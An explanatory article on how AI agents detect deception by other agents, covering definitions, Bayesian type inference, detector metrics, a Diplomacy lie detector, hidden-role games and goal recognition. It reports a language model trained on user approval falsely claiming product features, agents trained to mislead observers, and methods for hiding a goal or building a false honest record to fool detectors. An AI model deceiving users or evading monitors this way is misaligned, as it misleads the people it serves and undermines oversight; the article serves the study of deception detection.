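# How AI agents detect deception by other agents

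## What deception is and what a detector must work out

Deception is the act of intentionally causing or sustaining in another agent a belief that the deceiver takes to be false, in order to further a goal. An AI agent, meaning a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, can meet it wherever it deals with an agent whose goals differ from its own. A selling agent may hide a fault from a buying agent, and a language model under test may hide what it can do from the model that grades it. The agent on the receiving end then has a detection problem. It sees messages, actions and answers to its questions, and from these it has to infer what the other agent believes and wants. (Another line of research looks for deception in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, but one agent can rarely look inside another.)

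In philosophy, to deceive traditionally means to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A common amendment also counts intentionally causing a false belief to continue (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). Sarkadi's *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the deceiver has an ulterior goal. Philosophers also treat "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that no deception has taken place if the target never comes to hold the false belief. Research on detection has to count attempts as well, because it aims to catch them before they work.

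### Deception and its neighbours

Suppose a software agent selling a used van has records showing that the gearbox is about to fail. If it tells a buyer that the gearbox is sound, it is lying. The most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that the listener will believe it. Lying and deceiving overlap only in part. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving them about where the man was.

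If the records wrongly show a healthy gearbox, the same sentence is an honest error. The buyer is just as misinformed, but nobody has deceived it.

Philosophers disagree about whether withholding a fact is deception, as when the seller never mentions the gearbox. Some count preventing a true belief as deception. Others reply that it leaves the buyer ignorant rather than mistaken. Silence more clearly fits the definition when the buyer already assumes that the gearbox works and the seller keeps quiet to preserve that assumption.

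The seller can also say that the van passed its last inspection, which is true, and leave out that the trouble began a week later. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement meant to mislead. A detector that only checks statements against the facts will miss it.

Lastly, the seller may never have opened the records, and may call the gearbox sound because that is what sells vans. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this indifference in language models. For a set of statements, they estimated the probability *p* that a model assigned to each being true, recorded whether the model claimed it was true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0), and computed the correlation *r* between *p* and *y*. Their index is 1 − |*r*|. A correlation near +1 means the model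 reports what it believes, and one near −1 means it systematically reports the opposite, which is lying. When the correlation is near zero, the model's claims have little relation to its beliefs, and the index approaches 1.

The same researchers tested a shopping assistant built on the model Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues call these claims deceptive. Whether the claims made without information are deceptive depends on what a deceiver must believe. Philosophers still dispute whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false, or whether it is enough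 not to believe it is true. A man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades someone that it is deceives them only on the second view.

### Two inferences

A detector has to establish that the other agent is causing or maintaining a false belief, and that it is doing so on purpose. A false statement alone is not enough to establish either.

The false belief that a deceiver aims to create is the conclusion the listener will draw, which may go beyond what the words say. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" says something untrue, but if both understand the phrase as a polite refusal, the visitor learns the truth. A true statement can also mislead. In an old joke, a traveller who really is going to Pinsk says so, expecting his distrustful companion to conclude that he is going to Minsk. Sarkadi's *Deception* models the basic move in logic. The deceiver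 wants the target to believe *q*, knows that the target accepts "if *p* then *q*", and asserts *p*, which it knows to be false. The target then infers *q*. A detector that examines only *p* may miss that the message was meant to make the target believe *q*.

Intention is harder to work out. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives two cases in which a sender causes a false belief without intending to deceive. In one, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the signal. In the other, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out.

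*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes further innocent or ambiguous explanations for AI behaviour that looks deceptive. The behaviour may be a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any thought about what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. The model may also be following instructions to play a deceptive character. Or the prompt may have changed what the model takes to be true, so that it sincerely contradicts its earlier answers.

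Smith and colleagues recommend separating these explanations by changing the circumstances and observing the behaviour. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, conditioning becomes more likely. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if her beliefs about her opponent were different. The distinction may matter little to the victim of a single false claim, since a buyer can lose as much to a reflex as to a plan. It matters to developers because they can measure a reflex and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver may adapt to the measurement.

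### Reading belief and intention off behaviour

All this talk of belief and purpose invites the complaint that nobody knows whether a language model has either. Ward and colleagues get round it by defining both in terms of what an agent does and would do:

- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false.
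- An agent *intends* to influence something if that influence was the reason for its choice. Had the effect already been in place, it would have chosen differently.
- Agent S *deceives* agent T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it.

Their main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before choosing whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 points if it isn't attacked, and another point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In one equilibrium, the signaller always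 defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 points by defending, but would earn only 1 by retreating because the target would attack. The target does better by sparing defenders than by attacking them, because nine in ten are strong.

In a round where the signaller is weak, the target holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong. It would attack if it knew the truth, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were certain to hold back anyway, the weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points, so it defends to prevent an attack. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong. All three conditions hold, and we can establish this without examining either player's internal workings.

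In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) wrote a program that checks every possible setting of a small game and reports deception if all the conditions for it hold in the same setting. But the program needs both players' full strategies, and checking every setting may become intractable in larger games.

Acting as though something is true, which philosophers call acceptance, differs from believing it. The target in the war game is only 90% sure that it faces a strong opponent, so one could object that it is making a sensible bet and believes nothing false. Ward and colleagues reply that acceptance is the notion that matters when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. That seems right for a detector, since the weak signaller benefits from the target's restraint whatever the target privately thinks. Ward and colleagues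 concede, however, that a yes-or-no notion of belief may measure deception less finely than a graded one.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) had earlier defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. Roughly, an agent has this incentive if it gains by influencing another agent through what it signals about some fact, and the other agent would act differently if it could observe that fact directly. This definition is simpler, but it also covers an AI that misleads a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions.

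Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) tried the test for intention on language models in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They guaranteed an outcome and checked whether the agent changed course. If it did, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They proved that this test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals, provided that the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and switches strategy only when the new one is strictly better. When they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued if the user mentioned an apple.

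In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text described until the user named the explosive, in which case the test gives the wrong result. Or it recognised the text all along, and the mention of C-4 made it favour caution over helpfulness, in which case the result may be right. In both readings, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. A detector that probes another agent by rewording a question also risks changing more than it meant to.

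### Theory of mind and reasoning depth

In a live exchange, a detector can rarely rerun events under changed conditions, so it has to predict what the other agent would have done under them. This requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. Psychologists have proposed two accounts of how people do this: they apply general knowledge about what others believe and want, or they reason from the other person's beliefs and goals as if these were their own. Sarkadi favours a hybrid of the two for artificial agents, partly because people who rely instead on surface cues, such as facial micro-expressions, detect deception only slightly better than chance.

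Agents also differ in how many layers of "I think that you think" they can represent. This is their reasoning depth, which some papers call depth of mentalising. Return to the buyer who hears that the van's gearbox is sound:

- At level zero, the buyer attributes no thoughts to the seller. It notes that most vans described as sound have turned out to be sound, and expects the same again.
- At level one, it reasons that the seller says so because the seller believes it. Now the buyer can allow for honest error, since the seller's belief may be wrong.
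- At level two, it reasons that the seller expects the buyer to believe the claim, and may have made the claim for that reason. Only here does deception become a possible explanation.

The deceiver needs only level one, because it only has to predict what the buyer will believe. A seller that also anticipates suspicion reasons more deeply, and may admit to a scratched door to seem candid. Sarkadi holds that an agent cannot deceive or detect deception without theory of mind. This is plausible for deception in the full, intentional sense, but less so for detection, because a program could flag suspicious messages from statistical patterns without modelling anyone's mind.

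### How to score a detector

To score a detector, an evaluator needs messages reliably labeled as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such labels are scarce for strategic deception by AI systems, because each label is a claim about what a model believed and intended. The measures below assume that reliable labels are available.

Suppose that 5% of messages are deceptive. This is the base rate, the share before anyone looks at the evidence. A detector catches 80% of the deceptive messages and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 messages, the expected counts are these:

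| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of deceptive messages that the detector flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of honest messages that it flags, which is 95 of 950, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are deceptive, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flagged messages are honest. Precision is low because honest messages outnumber deceptive ones nineteen to one, so flagging 10% of the honest messages produces more flags than flagging 80% of the deceptive ones.

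Precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, equals *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate of deception. If a detector catches 80% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, its precision is 89% when half of all messages are deceptive, but about 30% when only 5% are. To reach 80% precision at the 5% base rate, it would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 1%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading at that base rate because this detector scores 89.5%, while one that never flags anything scores 95%.

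*F1* is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.43, but it would be 0.84 if half the messages were deceptive. F1 scores from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

Many detectors give each message a score and let the user choose the threshold for a flag. *AUROC* summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive message scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the base rate of deception, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in use.

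A detector is well *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives match how often messages are deceptive, so that about 70% of the messages it scores at 70% are deceptive. A detector can rank messages perfectly and still be badly calibrated, and good calibration on one set of messages may not carry over to another. For example, a detector may be calibrated on an even mix of honest and deceptive messages. If it is then used where only 5% of messages are deceptive, and nothing but the base rate has changed, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of only about 32%.

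## Weighing honest and deceptive explanations

A false statement can come from a liar or from an honest agent that made a mistake. A detector that uses Bayesian inference weighs these explanations by comparing how strongly each one predicted the behaviour it observed. It keeps a list of *types*, which are possible descriptions of the other agent, and gives each a probability. It revises those probabilities after every message or action.

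A type covers an agent's goals, its beliefs and its way of choosing actions. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games in which players know things their opponents don't. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action the agent could take next.

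### Bayesian inference over types

The method has four steps:

1. List the types that the other agent might be. The shortest useful list is "honest" and "deceptive".
2. Give each type a prior, which is its probability before any evidence. The base rate of deception is a natural choice.
3. For each type, work out the likelihood of what the agent has just done, meaning the probability that an agent of that type would do it.
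4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

For a type θ and an observation *x*, this gives

P(θ | *x*) = P(*x* | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(*x* | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every type θ′ on the list. The updated probability then serves as the prior for the next observation.

Suppose a supplier's software agent reports whether a refrigerated load stayed cold, and the buyer's agent can check the report later. The load has warmed up, and the supplier earns more if the buyer believes it stayed cold. The buyer's agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the supplier's agent is deceptive. A deceptive agent would report falsely 80% of the time in this situation, while an honest one would do so by mistake 5% of the time.

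After one false report, the weight is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the deceptive type and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the honest type. Dividing 0.08 by the total of 0.125 gives a probability of deception of 0.64. The table shows how this probability changes with the circumstances.

| Observation | Likelihood if deceptive | Likelihood if honest | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false report | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
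| Two false reports, with independent errors | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.97 |
| Two false reports, where one broken sensor could explain both | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.59 |
| One false report when a lie would not pay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If a broken sensor could explain both errors, the second false report lowers the probability of deception from 0.64 to 0.59, because an honest agent with a broken sensor is certain to repeat its error, while the deceiver lies only 80% of the time. A detector that wrongly treated the errors as independent would put this probability at 0.97.

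The last row covers a contract that pays the supplier the same whatever the temperature was. A deceptive supplier has no reason to lie under this contract, so its reports are false as often as an honest supplier's, and a false report doesn't help the detector tell which type it faces. How much a false report should change the detector's belief depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the likelihood of the report under deception divided by its likelihood under honesty. The ratio is 16 when the supplier gains from lying and 1 when it doesn't.

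The same reasoning applies to true reports. When a deceiver would gain from lying, a true report lowers the probability of deception from 0.1 to about 0.02, because the deceiver tells the truth only 20% of the time and the honest agent 95%. The probability stays at 0.1 after a true report if lying would gain the deceiver nothing. A deceiver can therefore build up a record of honesty when it has nothing to gain from lying, and this will fool a detector that ignores incentives.

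The result also depends on the prior. If the buyer's agent had started at 0.01, one false report would have raised the probability of deception to only 0.14. Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that priors can significantly affect how well an agent does, even in the long run. They also show that the usual method of multiplying likelihoods can lead to incorrect beliefs in some cases, such as when the other agent switches between types.

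The 80% lying rate need not be fixed in advance. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019), each type has parameters that an agent estimates while it works out which type it faces. The method still assumes that the true type is on the list, and it can fail badly when it isn't.

### Incentives and costless messages

Two agents usually share some interests and not others, so the incentive to lie is often a matter of degree. Economists study this with models of *cheap talk*, in which messages are free to send and the receiver can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the quantity. Messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

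In a standard case from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a seller makes claims to a buyer about a van whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to estimate the quality accurately, but the seller wants the buyer's estimate to exceed the true quality by a fixed bias *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the buyer's estimate and the estimate that side wants. If the buyer took claims literally, the seller would add *b* to every claim, so precise claims can't be credible.

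Claims about ranges can be credible. In equilibrium, each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, where *b* is the seller's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the seller can convey only whether the quality is below or above 0.3, and the buyer estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A seller whose van has a quality of exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so the seller gains nothing by switching its claim. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven ranges are possible. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the seller can convey nothing about the quality. Each message is then equally likely whatever the quality, so hearing it should not change the buyer's beliefs.

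The ranges are widest at the top because the seller wants to exaggerate. High claims are therefore the least precise, and a detector should infer less from them.

When one side's gain is always the other's loss, cheap talk conveys nothing useful. But a seller can be biased about one question and indifferent about another. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one it sells, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller therefore has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. A detector should therefore assess the incentive to lie separately for each claim.

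These models have limited bearing on detection because the receiver knows the sender's bias and discounts every message correctly, so nobody is deceived in the sense used here. They are useful for working out how much a receiver can learn from a message when it already understands the sender's motives. Messages are also rarely free of consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, models in which information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but can't lie. A supplier who risks losing a contract if caught lying is somewhere in between, and a detector should weigh that risk against the gain from lying.

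### How people use payoffs

Unlike the buyer's agent, a detector often can't check whether a report is false and has to judge it by its content. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) studies how people do this. In its model, the receiver considers how common each state of the world is, what a sender would report in each state, and what it would gain or lose by making an accusation. The sender chooses its report by predicting which claims the receiver will challenge.

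In a test of the model, 212 students played a game in which a sender drew ten marbles from a box and reported how many were red. A receiver who couldn't see the draw then accepted or rejected the report. If the receiver accepted, the sender earned a point for each red marble reported and the receiver earned a point for each blue one. If the receiver rejected a false report, the sender lost 5 points and the receiver gained 5. If the receiver rejected a true report, both players scored as if it had been accepted, but the receiver also lost 5 points.

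For some participants, Oey and colleagues reversed the colours, so that the sender earned points for blue. They also set the share of red marbles in the box to 20%, 50% or 80%. Participants switched roles after each of 100 rounds. They believed they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer.

Senders lied more when the truth was worse for them. When they earned points for red, the odds of a false report fell by about a quarter with each additional red marble they drew. They also kept their lies plausible. With five red marbles drawn, the average false report was 4.8 when 20% of the box was red and 6.3 when 80% was. (These figures count every false report as a lie, including accidental ones.)

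To summarise the receivers' behaviour, Oey and colleagues estimated which report they were most likely to accept:

| Share of red marbles in the box | Sender earns points for red | Sender earns points for blue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Receivers favoured reports that went against the sender's interest. If they had ignored payoffs, they would have favoured the most likely draw, which is 5 when half of the marbles are red. They also accepted higher numbers when the box contained more red marbles.

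Oey and colleagues take this as evidence that receivers reason about the sender's goals, but the receivers' own payoffs could also explain it. When the sender earns points for red, rejecting a report of *k* red marbles earns the receiver more on average than accepting it only if the probability of a lie is above 5/*k*, which is 71% for a report of seven and 50% for a report of ten. For a report of five or fewer, rejecting never earns more, even if the report is certainly a lie. Receivers may therefore have accepted low reports because they had no points to gain by rejecting them, whatever they thought of the sender. An artificial detector's estimate of how likely a message is to be deceptive is likewise separate from its decision to challenge the message.

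The evidence about senders is clearer. In a second experiment with 258 students, the sender saw the whole box while the receiver saw only the marbles behind a window, whose mix could differ greatly from that of the whole box. The size of the lies was much more closely related to what the receiver could see than to what the sender knew to be true. Senders also lied more often when the receiver's view made high numbers look likely.

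An implausible claim can expose a liar who misjudges its audience, but a capable deceiver will tailor its claims to what the detector already believes. The stakes were low in both experiments, and constantly switching roles may have encouraged people to think about the other side.

### Scoring offers in Diplomacy

A detector that knows the payoffs can compute incentives directly. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private messages and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can break their promises. In a typical lie, a player offers to support another player's attack in exchange for help, but doesn't intend to return the favor.

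The detector first uses a language parser to turn a message into the moves that the proposer requests and the moves that it promises. It then borrows a component of Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a level competitive with people. This component, the *value function*, estimates how well a player will do in the rest of the game after a given combination of moves. From it, the detector computes three quantities:

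- *Bait* is how much the recipient would gain by doing what the proposer asks, if the proposer keeps its promise.
- *Switch* is how much the recipient would lose if it complied and the proposer broke the promise.
- *Edge* is how much the proposer would gain from the recipient's compliance while following its own plan instead of the promised one.

Write *u* for the recipient's estimated value and *v* for the proposer's. In each pair of moves, the recipient's comes first, *r* and *p* are what the players would otherwise do, and *r*′ and *p*′ are the moves in the proposal. Then

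bait = *u*(*r*′, *p*′) − *u*(*r*, *p*′)

switch = *u*(*r*′, *p*′) − *u*(*r*′, *p*)

edge = *v*(*r*′, *p*) − *v*(*r*, *p*)

When all three values are high, the offer is tempting to accept, but breaking it would hurt the recipient and benefit the proposer. None of the three directly measures the proposer's incentive to lie, which is the difference between what it would gain by breaking the promise and what it would gain by keeping it. A small neural network uses the three values and a numerical representation of the message's text to classify the message as deceptive or not.

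Wongkamjan and colleagues trained and tested the network on messages from twelve games between people, in which the players had marked their own lies. Because the players knew what they intended, using their labels avoids much of the difficulty of judging intention from outside. The test set had 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies.

Two of the comparison methods prompted the language model Llama 3.1-8B. In *direct judgment*, the model was given the message, the board and the moves that Cicero expected the proposer to make, and classified the message as deceptive or not. In *alignment judgment*, it compared the expected moves with the promised ones, and the message counted as deceptive if at least as many moves conflicted with the promises as matched them. Another comparison method was an earlier neural network designed for the same data.

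| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector using bait, switch and edge | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |

With direct judgment, Llama caught more than half of the lies, but it also flagged 412 of the 920 honest messages. The likelihood ratio of its flags was only about 1.2, so a flag raised the probability of a lie from 8% to about 9.5%. Llama tended to treat any departure from Cicero's expected moves as a sign of deception, although a Diplomacy player often has several sensible options.

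An incentive to lie makes a lie more likely but does not prove it. The payoff-based detector caught only about 19 of the 80 lies but flagged just one honest message, in which Germany promised Russia that it would not interfere with a manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

Wongkamjan and colleagues aimed for high recall so that the detector would prompt players to think twice about suspicious offers. Its warnings are usually right, but it misses three lies in four. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposed moves for the parser to extract, so the detector had nothing to evaluate. These included feigned friendship and false excuses. When the researchers corrected the parser's errors by hand, recall rose only to 0.300.

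The precision of 0.950 is also uncertain because it is based on about 20 flagged messages. Four more false alarms would have lowered it to 0.79. In a second test, on a large collection of games involving people and Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the detector's flags, compared with 28.2% for Llama's alignment judgment. The reviewers could only check whether players had kept their promises, and a player may break a promise after an honest change of mind.

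The comparison suggests that payoffs help, but doesn't show how much. The payoff-based detector was trained on labeled lies from these games, while Llama was a small model that was prompted. Wongkamjan and colleagues also didn't test their detector without the three payoff numbers, so some of its advantage may come from what it learned about the wording of lies.

### Inferring roles in hidden-role games

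Social deduction games, in which some players hide their role from the rest, suit Bayesian inference particularly well. The rules specify the types and how many players belong to each, which gives the detector its priors. In Avalon, for example, good players try to complete quests and evil players try to sabotage them. A quest can fail only if at least one player sent on it is evil.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives a small puzzle based on this game. Two of five players are evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does a quest by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain an evil player, which accounts for both evil players, so Eve must be good. The probability that each of the others is evil rises from 40% to 50%. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters failed to work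 out that Eve was good.

In their Avalon agent, GRAIL, Rahimirad and colleagues therefore use a program separate from the language model to infer which players are evil. A neural network trained on records of more than 100,000 games estimates how likely each player is to be evil, given the parties, votes and quest results so far. The program combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two of the six players are evil. The language model processes the conversation and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same.

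Playing as the good team, GRAIL won 75% of its games against four kinds of opponent, compared with 71% for the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. The difference is about three games in 80, so it could easily be chance. GRAIL generated less than a tenth as much text as DeepSeek-R1. Winning also depends on persuading teammates, so the win rates don't measure detection alone.

GRAIL learned from records how good and evil players behave. The calculation is simpler if the observer knows each role's *policy*, the probability that a player in that role would take each action in each situation. These probabilities are the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. A deceiver can also use them to calculate how suspicious each of its possible actions would look.

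Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents to weigh honest and deceptive explanations in a game called Rescue the General. In the main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier cuts wood. Blue soldiers can't see anyone else's role, so they have to infer it from how the others move and shoot.

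Suppose a blue observer thinks another soldier has a 20% chance of being red, a 20% chance of being green and a 60% chance of being blue. The soldier walks towards a tree, which a green soldier would do 60% of the time and a red or blue soldier 10% of the time. The overall probability of the action is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2. A red soldier is half as likely as this to take the action (0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5), so the observer's belief that the soldier is red halves to 10%. If the soldier is red, it has misled the observer.

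Aitchison and colleagues call this factor ρ and gave red agents a bonus of −log ρ during training, in addition to the game's rewards. The bonus is positive when an action makes the agent's true role seem less likely and negative when it makes that role seem more likely. If the observer already knows the role, ρ is close to 1 and the bonus is almost zero.

The calculation is harder when players see different parts of the map. Shooting towards the general looks very suspicious if the observer knows the shooter can see the general, but may look harmless otherwise. The red agent must therefore estimate what the observer thinks the red agent can see. Aitchison and colleagues trained a network to predict directly how other players would expect the agent to act in each possible role. The network learned from those players' actual predictions, which a deceiver would not have in a real encounter.

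By the end of training, blue players gave an average probability of 0.707 to other players' true roles when facing ordinary red agents, and 0.617 when facing red agents trained with the bonus. Aitchison and colleagues put the score for simply using the number of players in each role at 0.659. These results are too uncertain to support their conclusion that the deceivers left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. Each average comes from four training runs, with margins of error of ±0.07 and ±0.08, so the two ranges overlap and both include 0.659. Also, the blue players were neural networks trained to guess roles, and did not apply Bayes' rule explicitly.

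Red agents gained little from deception. A red agent scores 10 for killing the general and −10 if blue rescues him, and the deception bonus raised red's average score only from −8.71 to −7.21. Without the bonus, red agents did not learn to deceive. Green players gradually learned to hide their role even without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red agents were posing as green, which made blue hostile to players who looked green. If so, red's deception also harmed green players.

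A red player could escape detection by acting exactly as a blue player would, since its actions would then be equally likely from either kind of player. But it would also be helping to rescue the general. To win, it eventually has to do something a blue player would be unlikely to do, such as heading for the general alone, and an observer can use such movements to infer its goal.

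## Inferring a concealed goal from actions

*Goal recognition* means inferring which goal an agent is pursuing from its actions so far. It is Bayesian inference over types that differ only in their goals. The detector must estimate how probable the observed actions would be under each goal, which is difficult because it often has no record of how this agent behaves. Detectors usually handle this by assuming that agents pursue their goals efficiently. If a robot's route is a sensible way to the loading dock but a poor way to the charging point, the robot is probably going to the dock.

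### Comparing costs

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) turned this assumption into a method. The detector needs a model of the environment, a list of possible goals and a planner, which is a program that searches for efficient sequences of actions. For each goal, the planner finds the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that does not. The more efficient the first plan is relative to the second, the more probable the goal.

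A simpler version compares the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions with the cheapest plan overall. Write *c*(*g*) for the cost of the cheapest plan for goal *g*, and *c*(*g*, *o*) for the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations *o*. The extra cost is

Δ(*g*) = *c*(*g*, *o*) − *c*(*g*)

and the probability of the goal is

P(*g* | *o*) = P(*g*) e^(−*β*Δ(*g*)) / Σ P(*g*′) e^(−*β*Δ(*g*′))

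where the sum runs over every goal on the list. The rationality parameter *β* sets how strongly the detector expects efficient behaviour. At *β* = 0 the actions carry no information. At *β* = 1, each extra step that a goal would require divides its odds by about 2.7.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, found that the simpler comparison gives the same result in less than half the time, except when the observed actions fit an optimal plan for several goals but are unavoidable for only one of them. Suppose an agent steps upwards, and one goal is directly above it while two others are above and to the side. The step fits an optimal plan for all three goals, but it is unavoidable only for the goal directly above, so the original method favours that goal.

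Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) on a grid and moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. Its true goal A is at (6,3) and a decoy B is at (3,6), each nine steps from the start. The detector considers the two goals equally likely and sets *β* to 1.

If the agent passes through (3,3), it has taken six steps and is three steps from either goal. Both totals are nine, so neither goal requires extra steps and the detector still gives each a probability of 50%. If the agent passes through (3,5), it has taken eight steps and is one step from B but five from A. The total is still nine for B but 13 for A, which is four extra steps. The probability of B is 1 / (1 + e^(−4)), or 98%.

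Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem. In one, a hacker attacked a network of up to 20 servers, and the detector had to choose among an average of 15 possible goals. When the detector saw 10% of the hacker's actions, the true goal always ranked first, though an average of 1.8 goals shared that rank. When it saw half of the actions, the true goal was always the only one ranked first. But these simulated hackers followed the most efficient plan and did not try to hide what they were doing.

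### Hiding a goal and simulating another

A deceiver can run the same calculation to predict what the detector will believe. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses it to design routes that conceal a destination. The paper distinguishes *dissimulation*, which hides the true goal by keeping another goal at least as probable, from *simulation*, which makes a false goal look more probable than the true one.

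On the grid, hiding is free. Every square from (0,0) to (3,3) lies on a shortest route to both goals, so an agent can walk to (3,3) at 50:50 all the way and then turn towards A, reaching it in nine steps. To simulate B, the agent can instead continue up to (3,5) before doubling back, which takes 13 steps:

| Square | Steps taken | Steps to A | Steps to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
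| (3,3) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| (3,5) | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| (5,5) | 10 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| (5,4) | 11 | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| (5,3) | 12 | 1 | 5 | 98% |

The steps already taken count equally towards both goals, so they cancel out. Only the agent's current position matters, however it got there.

Masters and Sardina call the final square at which the true goal is not yet the most probable the *last deceptive point*. Here it is (5,5) on the detour and (3,3) on the direct route, both three steps from A. No route can do better. Writing *d* for the shortest distance and S for the start, the deception must end within a radius of

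*r* = (*d*(A, B) + *d*(S, A) − *d*(S, B)) / 2 = (6 + 9 − 9) / 2 = 3

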